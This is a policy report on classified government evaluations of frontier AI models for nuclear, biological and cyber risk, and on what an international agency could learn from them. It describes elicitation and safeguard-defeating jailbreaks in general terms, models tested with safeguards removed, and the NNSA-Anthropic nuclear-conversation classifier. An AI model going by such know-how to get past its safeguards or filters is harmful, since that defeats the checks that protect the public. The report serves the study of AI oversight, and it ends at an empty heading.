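# Classified AI evaluations and what an international agency could learn from them

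## Who tests AI models for governments, and why an international agency would need the results

Several governments now test the most capable AI models to learn how much they could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer networks. Officials with security clearances do part of this work, using secret test questions and pass marks. The results matter well beyond the country that ran the tests, because a company can put the same model on sale in most of the world on a single day. If states set up an international agency to judge AI risks, it would probably have to rely in part on national testers' findings, and national secrecy rules would determine how much of them it could see.

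In a hypothetical case, a national institute tests a new model a month before its release and concludes that it gives serious help with a biological weapon, because its advice could get a user with ordinary laboratory training past a step that usually defeats amateurs. The institute warns an international body, whose staff ask for the evidence. A full answer would include the testers' questions, the model's replies, the experts' reasons for judging those replies correct, and the score the institute had set as its threshold for raising the alarm. Much of this would also help someone who wanted the weapon, and some of it may be secret by law. The international body may therefore get a one-page summary, a bare statement that the model is too dangerous, or, if officials in the institute's country object, nothing. It must then decide whether to warn its member states, some of which will suspect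 that the institute's government just wants to keep a foreign product off the market.

### What an evaluation measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

Results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A tester who tries once will most likely record a failure, while a tester who tries ten times will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same task and truthfully report opposite results. A report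 of "no dangerous ability found" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers looked.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what evaluators need to settle before anyone can compare their results: the settings under which the model produces its output, the scoring criteria, how they elicit the model's capabilities, and the logs they keep. The logs matter most when the model works as an agent, carrying out a chain of actions without a human prompt at each step. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a specialist in agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which only the full record of its steps would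 reveal. Officials would be less willing to hand over that record than any other part of a weapons or hacking test.

A threshold is the level of capability at which a company or government considers a model dangerous enough to trigger some action, such as a delayed release or tighter safeguards. Setting a threshold, unlike measuring a score, requires deciding how much risk to accept, and two governments may reasonably set it in different places. AISI reports that INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises testers who are short of time or computing power to start by settling what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. An outsider who is told that a model has crossed a threshold, but not where the threshold lies, learns only that officials in another country are worried.

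### What it means for a test to be classified

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and officials choose among them by how much they expect disclosure to harm national security. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, with most routine government business in the lowest. A reader of Secret or Top Secret papers normally needs a clearance, which the state grants after a background check, and a need to know, which means that even a cleared official may open a file only if her work requires it. A classified environment is a set of rooms, computers and networks that a government has approved for such material. Testers who bring an AI model into one can ask it secret questions and check its replies against secret facts, but the questions, replies and scores may then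 be as secret as those facts. National governments decide who gets a clearance and who has a need to know, and a job at an international body confers neither.

Testers also withhold some unclassified information. Contracts require them to keep developers' trade secrets private, and they hold back test questions so that developers do not train the next model on them, even by accident.

### The American testers

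The main civilian tester of AI models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements and most of its published work date from when it was called CAISI.

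In 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes a further instruction to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An international agency that hoped to restrict models on the basis of CAISI's findings would therefore be asking for help from an office instructed to resist much of what the agency might do.

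CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. All five companies that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts as the major frontier labs now take part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break that figure down by subject or say how many of the tests used secret material.

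Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do without safeguards, but an alarming score on one does not show that the public could get the same help from the released version. A government that shared the score without saying that the safeguards had been weakened or removed would mislead the recipient.

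NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will be tested there. That claim is stronger than NIST's wording supports, since an agreement can allow for testing that rarely happens. Still, the previous year's mandate had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, and the new terms at least make it possible for the same models to move from unclassified tests to classified ones.

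Much of the secret knowledge sits in other agencies, and CAISI reaches it through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, first published in November 2024, names the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence;
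- the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, together with ten laboratories that it owns;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members develop tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The arrangement makes practical sense because a computer scientist may know how to get a model to answer a question about weapon design but lack the means and the clearance to tell whether the answer is right.

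### Whether the agreements of May 2026 still stand

The Commerce Department's page about the agreements disappeared within days of the announcement. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report (Rozen, 2026), found that the link was dead on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House responded to Reuters's questions. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), citing the Washington Post, attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, where officials were arguing over how large a role the intelligence agencies should have in assessing new models. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean the programme was over.

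I have found no report since then that the agreements were cancelled and no official confirmation that they still hold, though they probably do. The quarrel seems to have been about who controls the testing and who gets to talk about it, and later events fit that reading. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which provides for a secret benchmark of cyber capability. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the centre would probably go on evaluating models internally. Senator Ted Budd protested in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed to the centre's public findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

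The centre's position has weakened since. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. His predecessor had lasted only days. In November AP found the centre still without a permanent head, operating on $10 million a year, and no longer publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others argue that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Neither side yet has evidence that a result was changed, but a foreign government that receives an unexplained American verdict now has one more reason to question who influenced it.

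The centre's reports on particular models, which an international agency would most want to read, have stopped, but tools and advice still appear. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first to come out of a partnership with the centre. NIST has also issued the centre's guidance on incidents during training and evaluation.

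### The British institute and the International Network

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also began in November 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it in February 2025 and shifted its focus towards serious security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of what advanced AI could do. It is a research body, not a regulator. It cannot forbid a release, and like CAISI it depends on developers' goodwill for early access. AP puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the latter receives roughly $80 million a year.

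Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network has no inspectors and no treaty to enforce, and its members have so far worked together on testing methods. China, home to the main foreign rivals of the leading American labs, is not a member, so an agency that took its evidence only from the Network would hear from the US government but not the Chinese government.

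### What an international agency would do with findings

No international agency has the task of judging AI risks or checking compliance with an AI agreement. What such an agency would need depends on what its members want from it.

If members want warnings, the agency has to know quickly which model is dangerous, in what way, and what a government should do about it. It could pass on a useful alert without seeing any test questions, just as a health authority can recall a medicine before explaining the chemistry. An error would cause an unnecessary scare or delay a product, and members might accept a trusted institute's word for a while.

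The agency needs more information to compare models across countries. To tell whether an American and a Chinese model are equally capable of helping with a cyberattack, it needs scores from the same test, or from tests whose scores it knows how to relate, and details of how testers elicited each model's capabilities. If each government reports only that its model is above a secret threshold, the agency cannot compare the two models, because the thresholds may differ.

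Judging compliance is harder still. If an agreement barred states from allowing the release of a model above a certain capability without strong safeguards, a government accused of a breach would ask to see the evidence. It would be unlikely to accept a one-line finding from a competitor's intelligence service. The judgment could also have financial consequences. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that, at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security.

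The United Nations has so far built bodies for discussion and for science. In September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a seat, and opened the search for an International Independent Scientific Panel of 40 experts. He promised that the panel would be an "early warning system and evidence engine" (Guterres, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). That is close to the warning task, but the General Assembly asked the panel to assess existing research and gave it no mandate to test models or to demand results from those who do. By July 2026 the panel was in place, and Guterres was naming international safety standards as one of his priorities, according to Berker (2026), in *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*.

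He went further on 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He called on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In the same speech he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and a greater ability for countries to test AI safety in their own conditions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Reports differ slightly on the first steps he suggested. *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, lists common safety standards, a system of risk assessment and minimum requirements for independent oversight. Head Topics'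 *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* has "a testing regime" in place of the risk assessment. The difference matters because governments can assess risks from documents alone, but a testing regime needs somebody with access to the models.

The call is not binding, and by the close of the summit its wording had softened to an appeal to member states "to begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and will have to leave the matter to his successor. Digi24 expects agreement to be difficult while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. An agency would need the secret findings of those two governments most.

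## Which parts of nuclear, biological and cyber tests are secret

An evaluation produces many records, and a government may have stronger reasons to hide some than others. It will probably refuse to give an agency the whole file, but it might disclose how many attempts the testers made at each task. The table splits an evaluation into nine parts.

| Part | What it contains | What could make it secret |
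|---|---|---|
| Questions | The tasks that testers set the model | They show which steps the testers think decisive, and developers could train a model on them |
| Reference answers | The replies that testers count as correct | They may be weapons information, or describe a software flaw that nobody has repaired |
| Expert graders | The specialists who judge open-ended replies, with their reasons | Names can reveal who works on weapons, and the reasons explain why a method works |
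| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts | A prompt that defeats safeguards would work for criminals too |
| Test environment | The computers, networks and laboratories | A copy of a real network shows how much the testers know about it |
| Transcripts | The full record of the model's replies and actions | A correct reply is as dangerous as the reference answer |
| Score | How often the model succeeded | A breakdown by topic shows where public knowledge runs out |
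| Threshold | The score that triggers some action | It shows how much help officials think an attacker needs |
| Conclusion | The judgment about the model | It may point to the intelligence behind it |

When one part of a test is secret, other parts that reveal it tend to be secret too. If a reference answer is secret, so is any transcript in which the model gives that answer, along with the grader's notes on why it is right. A specific enough question can also reveal its answer.

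Elicitation methods can be too sensitive to publish even when they involve no classified information. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released days earlier, and the company took it offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic thought officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a technique for tricking a model past its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The company replied that the software vulnerabilities found with the technique were "relatively simple" and that other models could find them too. An outsider would have needed the jailbreak itself to judge who was right, but neither side could safely publish it while the model was on sale.

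### Nuclear tests, where the correct answers are secret

In the United States, information about how to design and build nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, a legal category of information that is secret from the moment it exists. A tester therefore can't simply look up the right answer or ask a specialist, as they could in most subjects.

Government experts who can grade a model's answers to weapon-design problems cannot explain their grades to company staff who lack clearance. Suppose an engineer without clearance asks her company's model to solve such a problem and gets two incompatible answers. A government physicist who told her which one would work would be giving her weapons information, even though the model produced both.

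Developers run into this secrecy when they try to write their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Research Update* (2026) explains that companies without realistic information about threats and weak points find it hard to work out how harm might occur, design tests for it, or set a meaningful threshold. The participants avoided this problem by studying theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants instead of weapon design. They also thought that an attacker's main obstacle was obtaining the material, and that knowledge mattered less. If so, a model could do well on a secret design test but add little to the danger from terrorists, although it could matter more to a state that already had the material.

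The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, is best placed to grade AI models' answers to nuclear questions. It leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, a Department of Energy page on the department's security work.

### How the NNSA tested Claude and helped build a filter

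The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The pilot programme then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Bringing the model into a top secret environment let the NNSA ask real questions without sending them to a company's ordinary servers.

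After a year of this, the two sides started work on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) said it was meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to list indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's account of the project, the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they turned it into the classifier.

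The partners then had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not release classified information and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. Anthropic generated these from NNSA examples, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on the prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct labels, harmful or benign. Anthropic then made changes and the two sides repeated the process.

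In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed make up all of the 3.8% of labels that were wrong. A set of 300 prompts would have contained only about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80, so the test does not rule out an error rate of that size. At that rate, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, the classifier would raise more than 30 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught.

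When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well but gives no error rates for real traffic.

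The government side gave Anthropic a list of indicators and some example prompts, and confirmed labels. It could do this because a filter only has to recognise what a user is after, and an expert can describe that without explaining how a weapon works. An international agency could probably receive a similar list, and Anthropic has offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But while outsiders have learned how well the classifier sorts invented prompts, that does not show whether Claude could help anyone design a bomb, and Anthropic's account includes no findings from the year of red-teaming.

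Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, doubts that the classifier was needed. She has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". In a summary on the institute's website, she argues that the classifier is beside the point if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that a model can only repeat what it has read. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets tried to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory judged their design credible. Testing whether a language model could do the same requires people who know the right answers, and they are not allowed to discuss those answers.

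It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Anthropic's models. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). CBS News reported that Anthropic sued and a federal judge blocked the restrictions. An international agency that relied on the NNSA's nuclear safety tests could have lost a source of evidence because of a dispute over military use.

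### The October 2024 memorandum and its repeal

The NNSA's work with Anthropic began six months before any presidential order for classified nuclear testing of AI models. The White House (2024) issued that order as part of National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. He gave the civilian US AI Safety Institute the lead on voluntary, unclassified tests but left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. The department had the following tasks:

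- Within 120 days, it was to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, in facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests and use Restricted Data. The plan included automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models in quickly.
- Within 180 days, it was to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model at the right classification level. Testers were to try the model largely as it came and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable.
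- Within 270 days and every year after that, it was to send the president a short summary of its findings, a recommendation on whether anyone needed to fix a problem, and a statement on whether the tests were good enough. The possible fixes included steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data.

Other agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute, the government's civilian testing body, within 30 days, but only as far as the protections for classified information allowed. The institute therefore could not count on seeing a classified result in full.

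On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The public text of the replacement contains no order to test models for nuclear risk. It tells intelligence and defence officials to draw up standard methods for testing AI in national security, at whatever classification levels are appropriate, and promises a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. Instructions to test models for nuclear risk may be in that annex, which an international agency could not read.

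The repeal removed an order to test, but the NNSA still has the power to test because the new memorandum doesn't change departments' legal authority. Lack of equipment may have held the work back more than lack of instructions. The 2024 memorandum had aimed for a rapid testing capability by February 2025. In a project that started in December 2025, the NNSA was still seeking money because limited infrastructure prevented it from evaluating models quickly, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, approved $28.4 million, but that money also covers a wildfire-tracking system and a tool for assessing radiological accidents.

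In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, proposed the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026). It would direct the NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for advanced AI, according to Exchange Monitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). A Senate bill, S. 2938, would go further. According to a summary by Congress Docket, it would establish standardized and classified testing at the Energy Department, require developers to hand over a model's code and internal parameters on request, and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying.

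### Biological tests and secrets that are not classified

A biological evaluation draws mostly on open research. American law makes bomb designs secret from the moment they exist, but it does not do the same for facts about a virus, and testers can often find specialists without clearances to write questions and grade replies. Testers still withhold a good deal. A list of the steps at which amateurs usually fail, with correct solutions, would help an attacker. Testers call such material hazardous and may withhold it whether or not any official has classified it. Other material is proprietary, such as trade secrets that developers protect by contract. The US government also marks some material as controlled unclassified information, which its staff must protect even though nobody needs a clearance to read it.

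How a foreign institute can get test material depends on whether the material is classified or is withheld only because it is hazardous or proprietary. An official who gives classified information to someone without a clearance may be committing a crime, and only the government that classified it can agree to its release. The institute or company that holds hazardous or proprietary material can often decide for itself whether to share it, although export controls cover some technical information. A confidentiality agreement and a secure reading room may be enough to protect this material.

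Institutes have no common rules for handling dangerous test questions. One may think a question too dangerous to email while another prints something similar in a paper, and they have no agreed way to vet recipients. Sharing therefore depends largely on whether two teams happen to trust each other. An international agency could help by writing shared handling rules, which would not require any government to change its secrecy laws.

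Some biological evidence is classified, including intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and assessments of which attacks a country's detectors or medicines would fail to stop. Biden's memorandum planned for secret tests that could use such evidence. It required the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the AI Safety Institute to write a roadmap within 210 days for classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats, and the Energy Department to start a pilot project within 270 days. In the roadmap, the agencies had to consider how to keep the evaluations from being mistaken for the development of offensive weapons (Center for Health Security, 2024).

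That worry is serious for international cooperation because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop biological weapons, and a closed facility where officials ask an AI model to help plan an attack could look like a breach from outside. Extra secrecy about biological tests can therefore make other governments more suspicious of the tests and less able to learn from them. The memorandum's repeal also cancelled the order for the roadmap, and the public text of the replacement does not mention biological or chemical testing.

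### Cyber tests

Unclassified cyber tests can use practice networks and flaws that software makers have already repaired. They are easy to share, but a model may have read about the flaws during training, and a practice network is usually simpler than a ministry's or a power company's. Government testers can make the tests more realistic with material that they would not want to share:

- **Unpatched vulnerabilities.** These are flaws that the software's maker has not yet repaired. Anyone who learns of one can use it against every system that runs the software.
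- **Offensive methods.** An intelligence agency may have its own ways of entering a network, moving through it and avoiding detection. A target that learned of them could block them and perhaps recognise past intrusions.
- **Knowledge of an adversary's systems.** A realistic copy of a foreign military network would show that someone had been inside the original, or had an informant who had.

Biden's memorandum told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations, and the United States has since adopted a secret cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Unlike facts about nuclear weapon design, a software vulnerability loses most of its value once the maker releases a patch and users install it. A government could therefore in principle release a test question a year later with little harm, but an agency that had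 to warn its members about a newly released model could not wait that long.

A model can also produce secret information during a cyber test. If it finds a previously unknown software flaw, an unclassified transcript then contains a working method for breaking into other people's computers. The testers have to restrict access to the transcript, and they or their government must decide whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it for intelligence work. A government that kept the flaw secret would have a strong reason not to show the transcript to anyone abroad.

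### How harmless facts become secret together

Officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified facts. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows this if the collection reveals a connection that the separate facts do not, and revealing it would harm national security. For example, a delivery schedule, a staff rota and a floor plan might each be harmless, but someone with all three could work out when valuable material will arrive and who will be guarding it.

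An evaluation can be secret as a whole even if none of its questions is. Each question in a set of 200 might come from a university textbook, yet the whole set could show which problems government experts think an attacker must solve to obtain a weapon, and in what order. A tester could truthfully tell an international agency that no single question was secret and still refuse to send the file. The agency might get a small sample instead, but it would have to trust the tester to pick a fair one.

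AI itself makes the problem worse, because models may be able to infer sensitive information from what is already public. Operators of civilian nuclear plants have long published a great deal about safety. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this may have posed less risk when people had to request the documents and piece them together by hand. Experts at its workshops thought a model might combine scattered public data to find a plant's weak points. In his memorandum, Biden similarly warned that AI systems had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. He asked defence, energy and intelligence officials to take this into account when deciding what to declassify. An official redacting a test report now has to consider what a model could infer from the remaining text, and the cautious choice is to redact more.

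### What a score can give away

Sharing only the scores from a secret test can still reveal what a government thinks is hard. If a model scored above 90% on four stages of a five-stage test and 10% on the fifth, a reader who saw the breakdown would learn that government experts consider the fifth stage necessary and that the public material the model learned from probably covers it badly. A weapons programme would then know to assign its best people to that stage.

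An overall score reveals less than a full list of results, and information theory can put a limit on how much. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a test has 200 questions, a full list of passes and failures can carry up to 200 bits, a total score carries fewer than 8 (the base-2 logarithm of the 201 possible totals), and a verdict of "above the threshold" or "below" carries at most 1. An agency and an institute could use this count to negotiate how much detail to release. But the count doesn't measure how sensitive the information is, and even the one-bit answer to "would this design work?" can be the information that matters.

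Repeated scores are riskier than single ones. If a government announces that one public model passed 30 of 100 secret tasks and that its successor passed 70, the newer model must have passed at least 40 tasks that the older one failed. Anyone can try both models, look for things that only the newer one can do, and narrow down what the secret test contains. An agency that wanted regular scores for every new model would be asking for this sort of series. A published threshold carries a different risk, since a developer can see from it how far it can go before the government acts.

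### The case for secrecy

One reason to keep test material secret is that a leak cannot be undone. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Within weeks, other attackers had built one of them into WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in hospitals and businesses around the world, even though Microsoft had already released a fix. A leak about nuclear or biological weapons could be worse, because no software update could protect against them. Material from a good evaluation is also unusually useful to an attacker, because experts have already identified the hard steps and marked the correct answers.

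Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each holder of a file had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, 20 holders together would run a risk of about 18%. Real recipients would not be equally careful, and spies would target the weakest. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* argues that when AI companies work with American nuclear laboratories, sensitive data becomes easier to attack as it moves across a wider network of organisations with uneven security. An international agency would widen that network further. Its members would include governments that spy on one another, and some might be the adversaries whose systems appear in a cyber test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear powers that signed it from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency's staff would include citizens of those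 other states.

Secrecy can also improve the evidence. If testers had to publish everything, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies would keep their best knowledge out of the tests, and companies might stop sharing models with the safeguards removed. The published evaluations would then measure the wrong things. Even if an international agency cannot read a secret test, the test may lead a government to demand a fix before a dangerous model is released to the public, which would benefit people in every country.

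The arguments for secrecy are strongest for reference answers, transcripts of correct replies, unpatched vulnerabilities and anything that exposes an intelligence source. They are much weaker for the date of a test, the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, how many hours the testers spent and how many attempts they allowed. These details would not help someone build a weapon, except perhaps where a very precise account hinted at the method. Officials still have an incentive to withhold them, because they may lose their careers for releasing too much but are rarely penalized for releasing too little. Secrecy can also hide a badly designed test or a politically convenient result from the outsiders who would often be best placed to notice it.

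## The secret American cyber benchmark of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered his officials to build a secret test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Executive Order 14409 is public, so outsiders can at least find out who runs the test, who decides what a result means and whom the government has to tell. The order covers cyber capability but not nuclear or biological risks. An international agency that wanted to know which American models are dangerously good at hacking would have to start here, because CAISI's public reports, the obvious alternative, almost stopped within days of the order.

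### What the order requires

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and required them to consult several others, including NIST and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House.

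Their first job was to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. Maintaining it properly means replacing tasks that have become too easy, so scores may not be comparable from one year to the next.

The same process must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, after he consults other officials. It is unclear whether he sets the threshold or only decides which models have crossed it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) interprets his role as judging individual models, while *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) assumes he does both. Nobody has to announce the threshold or the names of the models above it.

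Officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define "researchers" or exclude foreign ones, but it does not mention foreign governments or international bodies. If an international agency asked for an assessment, officials could lawfully refuse without giving a reason, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. Hickok points out that even a company's own engineers might not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearances.

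The officials' second job was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to help secure critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The period ends when these partners get the model, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before release, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that allowed three would still comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to find the risks. If testers needed all 30 days, an international agency would hear their conclusion, at best, when the trusted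 partners were about to start using the model.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit. A developer can therefore release a powerful model without showing it to the NSA first. But this limit applies only to that section, and officials have other powers. The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June also covered a second Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit later filed to open a lawsuit, public access to both models ended worldwide within ninety minutes, and nobody had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. Officials at first let only government-approved partners back onto Mythos 5, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. A company that had watched this might be reluctant to turn down a voluntary review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,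 a think tank that favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The order classifies the benchmarking process. It does not classify the voluntary framework, and officials have kept that private by choice.

| Item | Status | Who can see it |
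|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Classified | Cleared officials |
| Assessment of a model | Comes out of a classified process | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Framework for developers | Unclassified, according to an official in August | Companies that the White House invited to a briefing |
| Names of trusted partners and criteria for choosing them | Unpublished | Unclear |

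On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official would not describe it, and said that although it was unclassified, this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Unlike the benchmark, the White House could share the framework with an ally or an international agency whenever it chose. The agency would learn from it how the Americans receive a model, who reviews it and what happens afterwards.

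### What leaked in August

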